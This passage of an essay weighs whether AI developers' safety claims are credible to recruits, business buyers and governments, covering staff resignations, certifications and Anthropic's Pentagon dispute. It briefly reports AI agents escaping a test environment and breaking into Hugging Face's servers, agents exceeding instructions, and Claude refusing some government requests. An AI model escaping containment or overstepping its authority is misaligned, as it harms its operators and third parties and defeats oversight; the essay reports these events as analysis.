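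If the ratios are about right, safety is only one possible reason for them. A fast-growing company has more jobs to offer, its shares may have further to rise, and people often like working at young companies. SignalFire does not mention safety as a reason in its report. It notes that Anthropic was "the hot new startup", while DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. It attributes Anthropic's appeal to researchers' autonomy, flexible working and a lack of "title politics", and suggests that engineers were drawn to a company whose product, Claude, they already liked using.

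The retention figures are even weaker evidence that researchers reward safety. DeepMind's retention rate came within two percentage points of Anthropic's, and Nolan reports that DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full pay. Those clauses would have raised DeepMind's retention rate, but they would also have reduced moves to Anthropic, which makes the 11-to-1 ratio a bit more impressive.

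Two months later the same firm gave a different explanation. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) calls Anthropic's mission its strongest advantage and says most employees stay because they believe in what they are building. It also reports that 88% of people offered technical jobs accepted, as did 95% of those offered sales and marketing jobs. SignalFire wrote the piece with Nick Lewis, one of Anthropic's heads of recruiting. Lewis presumably knows what candidates tell him, but he has the same reason as Amodei to believe them.

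Individual cases are sometimes clearer. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and went to Anthropic. Lazzaro points out that his new job was almost identical to the old one, so the work can't explain the move. But Leike specialises in safety and probably cares about it far more than an engineer who makes models run faster.

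A proper test would follow Stern and compare the pay different AI companies offered the same person, along with what that person believed about each company's safety practices. SignalFire's data contain neither pay nor beliefs. They are also dated, since the retention analysis covered 2023 and 2024. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and describes that as early, so most of the company's 5,300 current employees probably arrived too late to be included.

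### Saying the right thing at interview

If a company prefers recruits who care about safety, applicants have a reason to sound as if they do. Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, whatever the role. Lewis told SignalFire that Anthropic is comfortable turning away even top candidates who don't connect with its mission. He also said that candidates receive detailed preparation materials and know in advance that the company is looking for "mission alignment". Anthropic encourages them to use Claude to prepare questions about its research.

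This is considerate to nervous applicants, but it also makes rehearsal easy. If the job pays $500,000 a year more than a candidate's next best offer, and an indifferent candidate needs two weeks and $20,000 worth of effort to learn to discuss AI risk convincingly, everyone will make the effort. By Spence's reasoning, the interview would distinguish concerned candidates from indifferent ones only if passing it cost the indifferent ones more than the job was worth to them.

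A candidate's work history is harder to fake. Someone who spent several years at a small safety nonprofit, when a technology company would have paid far more, has shown a preference that another candidate couldn't imitate after two weeks of reading. But a company that required such a history would quickly run out of engineers to hire.

It's hard to know how many candidates rehearse views they don't hold. The temptation to do so has grown, since the average Anthropic employee's stake was worth more than $40 million when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Fore reports that Amodei wants new hires to focus on more than money. But a safety reputation that helps a company succeed also makes its jobs more attractive to people who care only about the success. They may be excellent engineers, but they are less likely to object when a launch comes too soon.

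### What staff said in 2026

Employees see what is listed in the right-hand column of the table, so they are the best-informed audience for a company's safety claims. Several spoke publicly in the second half of 2026.

Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

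Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon didn't say either company's safety work was fake. He said it was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under. A company can mean what it says about safety, do real work on it and still take risks that its own staff consider unacceptable. In that case, Coxon's complaint would be true, but "performative" would be the wrong word for the work.

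There are reasons to take him seriously. He told Axios that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). He also said he was leaving the industry, so he wasn't advertising a new employer. His posts did reach more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but he could hardly have counted on that when he gave up the options. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the agency's requests for comment.

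Afterwards, two people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with much of what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These statements are useful as evidence partly because neither would make good recruiting material.

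David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left at the start of October. He argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this no longer works with such capable systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He praised his colleagues but thought OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted it to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

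OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week it shelved the launch of a new model that had failed its safety tests. Shelving a launch is expensive, and this decision is evidence against the idea that launches always take priority over safety, though it doesn't refute Robinson, who was describing a longer period.

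*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how careful people can end up making less careful decisions. Zarkesh believes Anthropic's founders were sincere and that it still selects altruistic staff. But if you think your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and then a reason to compromise on safety to do so. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

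He gives two examples of safety policies that he says gave way to competition. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. It also reversed a decision to end "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it does not keep business customers' data. (Retained data can help a company detect misuse.)

Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei similarly says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead. Such claims are more convincing from Zarkesh, who has left the company and is no longer sure that it does more good than harm.

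Part of the letter is a reason to put less trust in staff's judgment of their employer's safety, even when they are content. Zarkesh says he didn't appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. He writes that people whose identity rests on doing good find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful. Recruits may therefore not simply discover the truth and quit, because those who would give up the most pay to work somewhere careful would also be the most distressed to find out that they don't.

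### The dismissals at OpenAI

Early in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not describe the violations more specifically. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

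Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

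In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe a company where people had been able to disagree openly and were encouraged to consult independent experts. They say they acted within the norms of the time. If OpenAI now punishes conduct that was normal a month earlier, they write, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement.

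Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect some information even from evaluators it trusts, and researchers working closely with outsiders during an emergency might share more than a written policy allows, especially if nobody had enforced the policy before.

OpenAI's later conduct doesn't settle the question either. The assessors it admitted to its secure workplace in November included METR and Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. A company trying to hide from evaluators would be unlikely to admit them, but one that wanted them to hear only what it had approved might well do so, as might one that only wanted better security.

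The effect on the remaining staff depends less on OpenAI's motives than on what those staff think is safe to say. If they can't tell which conversations might get them fired, some will say less than the policy permits. OpenAI had already drawn criticism in 2024 for severe agreements that barred former employees from disparaging it, as Lazzaro mentions. When departing staff are under such agreements, recruits can learn very little from their silence.

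### Whether resignations punish empty claims

When people resign over safety, the company loses their skills, and future recruits learn something they could not have seen for themselves. Suppose a well-publicised resignation cuts the value recruits place on a company's reputation by a fifth. In the earlier example, where 500 recruits each value that reputation at $100,000, this costs the company $10 million a year. A company that expects to lose $100 million from a month's delay may still accept that loss.

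Resignations also change who is left. Suppose a hundred people work on a new model and twenty of them would object to an unsafe launch. If ten of the twenty resign and one of their ten replacements would object, the company has eleven objectors instead of twenty. The next unsafe launch will be easier, which could suit a company that wanted to be careless.

Which effect is larger depends partly on how much objectors can achieve by staying, and they have had some success. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training partly in response to such concerns. The letter was not the only reason for the pauses, since the companies were also dealing with models that had broken into real computer systems. Still, a developer can replace one researcher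 much more easily than several hundred.

Coxon's resignation drew a lot of public attention to AI risk. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of interest over the following days, which the heads of frontier companies added to by calling for a slowdown themselves. It's hard to say how much he influenced those calls, since both companies had begun pausing some work before he left. His case was also unusual, because very few resignation posts reach 100 million people. Someone who leaves quietly may deprive the company of an objector without warning anybody.

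Where departing researchers go also matters. When Leike moved to Anthropic, OpenAI lost a leading safety researcher and a competitor gained one, as the race to the top requires. This pressure works only while researchers think some employer is noticeably more careful than the others. Coxon had worked for both companies and trusted neither, so no competitor gained from being more careful when he left.

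## Business customers and the demand for assurance

Companies that buy AI have more to spend than any other private audience. According to AI Time Journal's *How to Choose an LLM Vendor in 2026* (2026), by August 2026 OpenAI was reporting that businesses supplied more than 40% of its revenue, and Anthropic was reporting that over 1,000 business customers were each spending more than $1 million a year. Customers of that size can demand audits and contractual promises, which recruits can't. How much these demands improve safety depends on what customers ask for and whether anyone checks the answers.

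### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose an insurer wants an AI assistant to answer policyholders' questions and draft letters about claims. It plans to buy one from a small software company, which builds its product on a frontier developer's model.

The insurer first sends the software company a security questionnaire about who can see customer data, whether the company encrypts it, and how soon the company would report a breach. The company writes the answers itself, so the questionnaire mainly tests whether someone there knows the expected answers. A false answer can still be expensive if the two companies end up in court.

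Next, the insurer asks for outside proof, usually a SOC 2 report on the company's security and perhaps a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A start-up without a SOC 2 report may lose the sale. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Scytale, which sells help with compliance, spread this message on billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week. Scytale profits when start-ups worry about losing sales, so its campaign is weak evidence of how many they lose.

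The insurer's staff then try the assistant on old claims. This is the only step where the buyer sees how the model behaves, and the staff mostly look at accuracy, speed and cost. They can't rely on the supplier's own test scores. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that such scores may be selective or hard to compare across suppliers, and found that the ranking of models changed substantially from one area of business to another.

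Business customers also can't rely on price to judge a model's safety. *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests models that act through other software, found that a model costing $0.24 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) took harmful actions 0.56% of the time, compared with 1.22% for a model costing $3.25. The cheaper model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, isn't typical of low-priced models because OpenAI built it for safety screening.

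If the trial goes well, lawyers negotiate how much downtime the insurer will tolerate, whether the supplier may train models on its data, and who pays if a policyholder sues. A promise to cover losses can be a costly signal, because a careless supplier should expect to pay out more often. But suppliers usually want to cap what they might owe. With a $300,000 cap, the supplier pays the same amount whether an accident costs $1 million or $100 million.

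Finally, the security officer, the lawyer and the head of the claims department each approve their part. Each would have to explain a leak or a lawsuit to the board, but none is responsible for asking whether the underlying model could help a stranger build a weapon. A complete file also protects them, because if the assistant fails, they can show that they followed the procedure.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 certify

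SOC 2 is an auditing framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An independent accountant examines a supplier's controls, such as its rules about who can open which files, against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The result is an examination report, not a certificate, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, though people often call a supplier "SOC 2 certified".

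A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report is much better evidence because it also covers whether the controls worked in practice over a period of time. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) notes that suppliers can share the reports with customers and regulators but not more widely. The public may see a SOC 2 logo on a website without being able to read what the accountant found.

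The supplier also decides what the accountant will examine. In *SOC2* (2025), the accounting firm KPMG tells suppliers to list the systems they want evaluated and to choose criteria based on what they have promised clients. ContractPodAI (2025), which sells AI software for managing contracts, chose security, availability and confidentiality. It left out processing integrity, the criterion most closely related to whether a system's output is right. A product that regularly misread contracts could get a clean report under the same criteria.

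ISO/IEC 42001 is specific to AI, but it covers how companies manage AI and "isn't a standard for AI tools" (ISO Quality Services, 2026). ISO (2023) sets requirements for an "AI management system", which includes an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers. The standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", so each company can choose methods that suit it.

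The standard's one requirement that goes beyond the customer's own interests is an impact assessment, in which a company considers what its AI systems could do to individuals and to society. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, so one certified company might tolerate one harmful answer in a hundred and another only one in a million.

A certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes. Under ISO's definition, an "organization" can be part of a larger body, and AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that this could be a single department. A developer could certify the department that runs its business product while the researchers training its next model work outside the certified system.

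Neither document describes how a model behaves or how likely it is to contribute to a catastrophe. Sellers of certification sometimes suggest that it shows more than it does. BSI (2025), which audits companies against ISO 42001, advertises that the certificate "signals to the market" a commitment to "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". A company can meet the requirements of ISO 42001 and still fall far short of the highest standards.

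Sound management still has some value, because a company that records its failures and makes somebody responsible for fixing them will probably repeat fewer of them. Good security at a frontier developer also makes a model's weights harder to steal, provided the audit covers the systems that store them.

Testing a model gives a buyer information that suppliers' certificates do not. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a Norwegian procurement case in which researchers used another AI model to judge the candidate models' answers. Borealis, a Norwegian model, failed critically in 15.3% of cases, compared with 22.8% for a version of Google's Gemma of the same size. But even the best local candidate passed only 21.7% of the tests. The researchers present such scores as material for experts to review, not as permission to deploy a model.

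### Which harms a buyer pays to prevent

Buyers normally pay for protection against losses they expect to bear themselves. Suppose an insurer can spend $200,000 on a privacy feature that would save it an expected $500,000 in fines and lost customers. It would buy the feature. Suppose a safeguard at the same price would prevent $5 million of expected harm to people who have never dealt with the insurer. If the insurer expects to be blamed for only 1% of that harm, the safeguard would save it $50,000, so the insurer would not buy it.

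Business customers have even less reason to pay for protection against catastrophic risk. If a frontier developer's model helped somebody cause an epidemic, an insurer would suffer along with everyone else, whichever model it had bought. If it paid extra for a developer with better protection against such misuse, its competitors would benefit just as much without paying anything.

Some buyer demands make safety work harder. Many buyers prefer that a developer keep none of their data, even though the data could help it detect misuse. Buyers also want uninterrupted service, so customers who lost access during OpenAI's pause in August might well prefer a supplier that doesn't pause.

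In other cases the buyer's interest and the public's coincide. An assistant that an attacker can trick into revealing claims files endangers both the insurer and its policyholders. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions may delete the buyer's records before it harms anybody else, so companies that use agents have a selfish reason to want models that stay within their authority. Building such models is one of the main goals of alignment research. Business demand may therefore do more to improve this part of safety as companies give agents more of their work.

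### How weak certification attracts the wrong applicants

Internet shoppers faced a similar problem in the late 1990s. They couldn't tell which websites would flood them with junk mail or infect their computers, so organisations such as TRUSTe began offering seals of approval for websites to display. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether the sites with seals were safer.

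Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software visited websites automatically, entered a different email address in each form, and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs the sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman combined the results for about half a million popular sites with the certifiers' lists of members.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. Here, about 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which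 have more ways to fail the tests.

Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that an offer attracts the people its maker least wants. Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year, about TRUSTe's top fee. A well-known honest shop might gain only $5,000 in sales from displaying it, because customers already trust the shop. A site that spreads spyware might gain $50,000. If both would pass the check, only the spyware site has a reason to apply. A signal separates good senders from bad ones when it is worth sending only for the good ones, and here it is worth sending only for the bad one.

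TRUSTe's checks were light. It relied heavily on information that sites supplied about themselves, and it revoked only two certifications in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The sites paid TRUSTe, so it lost a fee whenever it turned one away.

A stricter programme, BBBOnLine, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and evaluated them in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although the difference from uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant. The extra checking led to a backlog of applicants, and BBBOnLine later stopped accepting new ones.

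Edelman also found that TRUSTe's membership got worse over time. In January 1998, none of its 28 certified sites was untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 sites were. The trend is approximate because he judged the earlier members by how they behaved later. He suggests that users learn slowly, which lets later, worse members benefit from the earlier members' reputation.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims may be true, but a site can improve and still be worse than average.

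A better objection from TRUSTe would have been that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe had no rule against bundled spyware or heavy emailing, so some of the 50 sites may have fully met its standard. Edelman answers that shoppers read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. A buyer who takes ISO 42001 certification as proof that a model is safe makes the same mistake.

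### Who pays for safety in Tsoy's model

Certificates would matter less if buyers could see directly how much a developer spends on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes such a market. One provider sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses customers or pays a fine. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge the agencies more for a safer model because that model saves them money.

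The provider begins by choosing how much safety training data to collect, and then it negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides how much data of its own to add, and the agencies compete for customers. The provider's data suit any one agency's work less well than the agency's own data do, so n pieces from the provider are worth only n^ρ pieces of an agency's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each agency has a target, K, beyond which more data would cost more than it saved. The agency collects

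k = max(0, K − n^ρ)

The target is

K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b measures how expensive it is to leave the model undertrained, A measures how strongly an agency's profit depends on its costs, λ is the price of a piece of data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. Agencies therefore set higher targets when accidents cost them more.

If ρ is one half and K is 200, the agencies respond to the provider like this:

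| Provider collects | Worth to each agency | Each agency adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 62,500 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

In this model, when the provider spends more, its customers, the agencies, spend less. Total spending never falls as a result, but it rises only after the agencies have stopped spending altogether.

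The provider also tends to stop collecting data too early, because negotiation gives it only part of what its customers save. With 200 agencies, equal data costs, a subscription fee and equal bargaining power, it would collect 2,500 pieces of data, although 10,000 would be best for the industry. The chatbots are equally safe in both cases, but the agencies together collect 10,000 extra pieces to make up for the 7,500 that the provider left out.

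Competition between the agencies, by contrast, generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. However, fiercer competition can reduce the agencies' profits so much that total spending on safety falls.

A law that sets a minimum level of safety for the finished chatbots has no effect if the minimum is below 200 and raises the total if it is higher. A law that applies only to the provider can easily fail to raise the total. If it required 10,000 pieces, the agencies would cut back and the total would stay at 200. Very strict rules could make the agencies give up AI or the provider leave the market. Higher fines for accidents generally lead to more spending. But if a regulator merely divides the existing liability between the provider and its customers, only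 the fees change, because the provider passes on its share. All these results assume perfect enforcement.

The agencies in the model know how much the provider has invested. If they had to take its word, it could collect 2,500 pieces and claim to have collected 10,000. Agencies that believed this would add only 100 pieces each, and the total would be 150. Tsoy doesn't analyse this case, but it suggests that a false safety claim can persuade customers to drop precautions they would otherwise have taken, as well as leaving the product no safer.

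Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the companies in the model count harm to other people only when it costs them money. An extension adds harm to consumers, but this doesn't always raise the best level of safety spending. A safer chatbot is cheaper to run, so companies use it more, which creates more opportunities for accidents.

### What business buyers choose

The best-known figures suggesting that business customers value safety come from a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Willison (2024) quotes its list of reasons companies gave for moving to a new model: security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). The top answer led by only two points, and because it combined safety with security, it doesn't separate companies worried about leaks from those worried about engineered viruses.

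A little over a year later, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed a non-random sample of 100 executives at large companies for another investor, the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* attributes Anthropic's rapid gains to its most advanced models, which 75% of its customers were using in production. But 65% of the executives preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could, citing trust along with easier integration and simpler purchasing.

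Price appears to be the main reason companies switch models. Dataiku reports that 55% of chief information officers had already changed models at least once, mainly to cut costs. Dataiku sells software for working with models from several suppliers, so it benefits if switching looks common. The research firm IDC (2026) advises buyers to weigh cost, performance and latency (the delay before a model responds), but does not list safety among the trade-offs.

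Spending records are better evidence of what companies buy, but they don't show why. The trade publication VKTR cites data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, in which April 2026 was the first month that more businesses used Anthropic than OpenAI. Safety could explain that, but so could coding ability, and a software executive told VKTR that choosing a model was "merely a numbers-based decision".

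Some buyers mention safety. Gunjan Patel, an engineering director at the security company Palo Alto Networks, said Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more" than other developers, according to VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's safety obsession became enterprise AI's killer feature*. The same article reports that Palo Alto Networks developed features 20–30% faster after choosing Claude, so it might have chosen Claude for speed alone.

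Most of these figures come from companies with a stake in the answer, and none isolates the effect of safety. A researcher could isolate it by asking purchasing managers to choose between pairs of offers that differ only in price and safety record. Until somebody does, the most plausible reading is that a supplier has to seem safe enough to be considered, and after that competes on price and capability. If so, a developer gains a lot from reaching the level buyers expect and very little from going beyond it.

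One encouraging finding in the 2026 survey is that 81% of the companies were using or testing three or more families of models. Such a buyer could punish a careless developer by moving some of its work elsewhere, without having to replace a whole system.

### Better products or better paperwork

Buyer pressure can produce real improvements. A start-up that needs a Type 2 report has to restrict access to its data and keep it restricted while an accountant checks. It might have put this off for years if no customer had asked for the report. Requiring suppliers to meet a standard before they can sell can do a lot of good when many of them don't yet meet it.

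Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a certification in October 2026 that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. AIUC's involvement is promising because its business includes insurance for AI agents. An insurer that has to pay after an accident has a reason to turn away bad applicants, an incentive that TRUSTe lacked. But AIUC is still concerned with business risk, so harm that the policyholder can't be made to pay for may not affect the price of insurance.

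The evidence that buyers mostly get paperwork comes partly from unresolved allegations against the compliance start-up Delve. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer, deepdelver, accused the company of giving customers fabricated evidence of tests and board meetings, and of using auditors who approved reports without proper checks. Delve disputes the claims and says the reports resemble one another because they use standard templates, according to Sherry, in *The Delve Scandal*. On its *System and Organization Controls* page, AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name.

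RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the whole market for SOC 2 reports with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron fraud. RISCPoint competes in this market and may gain if buyers become suspicious of other firms' reports.

The incentive exists whether or not the accusations are true. The supplier chooses and pays the auditor, often in a hurry to close a sale. If a $10,000 report and a $60,000 report both satisfy the insurer's purchasing department, the supplier has little reason to buy the more thorough one.

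The insurer could change this by reading the report, specifying which systems the report must cover, and asking about every control that failed. It could also use the contract to require tests of the assistant's behaviour, which a supplier can't pass with a template. But this takes skilled staff, and an insurer with hundreds of suppliers will probably do it for only a few.

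## Governments as customers

A government that buys AI must follow purchasing rules it set in advance, and it can examine a supplier far more closely than an insurer can. The elected politicians who direct it may care about a supplier's opinions as well as its product. It also regulates the companies it buys from, so a supplier that displeases it can face stricter regulation as well as lose a sale.

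### What a supplier has to prove

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the main rules for most US agencies in 2025. Its April memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, directs agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. A companion memorandum covers "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives benefits. Agencies must test systems for these uses and assess their likely effects before using them, so they need suppliers willing to help.

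The political direction is clearest in a third memorandum, from December 2025, which carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It makes truthfulness and ideological neutrality contract requirements for language models. Suppliers must also provide documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, which they can do without changing the model.

The April memoranda exempt national security systems, but their suppliers face closer checks. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the checks on Anthropic. A security agency within the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. In June 2025 Claude also passed FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme, at the highest levels for unclassified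 information. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new model before the military uses it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests.

The European Union puts more of the burden on the supplier. Under its AI Act of 2024, a company that sells a "high-risk" system, such as one that assesses benefit claims, must manage the system's risks, document how it works and show that it is accurate, secure and open to human oversight. Public bodies must assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. For most high-risk uses, though, the supplier judges its own compliance. These duties take effect later than the Act's bans.

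| Check | What the supplier must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret clearance | That it can protect classified work | A Pentagon security agency |
| FedRAMP | That its cloud service protects government data | For Claude, the General Services Administration and the Pentagon |
| Tests before military use | How the model behaves on realistic tasks | The Pentagon and cloud companies |
| OMB rules | Documents about the model; contract terms on data and neutrality | The agency that is buying |
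| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, accuracy, security, human oversight | Mostly the supplier; national authorities can investigate |

The Pentagon's tests are better evidence than most of what private buyers see. But they measure whether a model suits the Pentagon's work, and the Pentagon may see refusals as a defect.

### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing it to use Claude for purposes such as offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could select and attack a target without a person deciding that it should. Anthropic couldn't see how the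 Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

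Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners if it did not give way by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

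At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside their military work. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies soon began ending their use of Claude. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

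### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Together, the rulings meant that Anthropic couldn't have Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

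On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, though she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and the government no longer disputed that Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. The law in this case covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that motive was irrelevant. The question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," the majority wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit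 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The majority also counted Claude's built-in restrictions as evidence of risk, because the restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem.

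On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November. In *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, Constantin (2026) suggests that the fight could not have taken this form in Europe. But the AI Act would not have settled it there, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

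### What rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It described the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would also keep control of its safety software.

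In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He wasn't impartial, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. Whether OpenAI obtained the limits that Anthropic was refused depends on the deal's wording. The Pentagon made a real concession if the deal forbids some surveillance that is legal. If it forbids only illegal surveillance, it adds little to the law, which Anthropic considered inadequate.

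Other developers that have signed Pentagon contracts since 9 January should also have accepted "any lawful use", if officials followed Hegseth's order.

### Whether the refusal was a sacrifice

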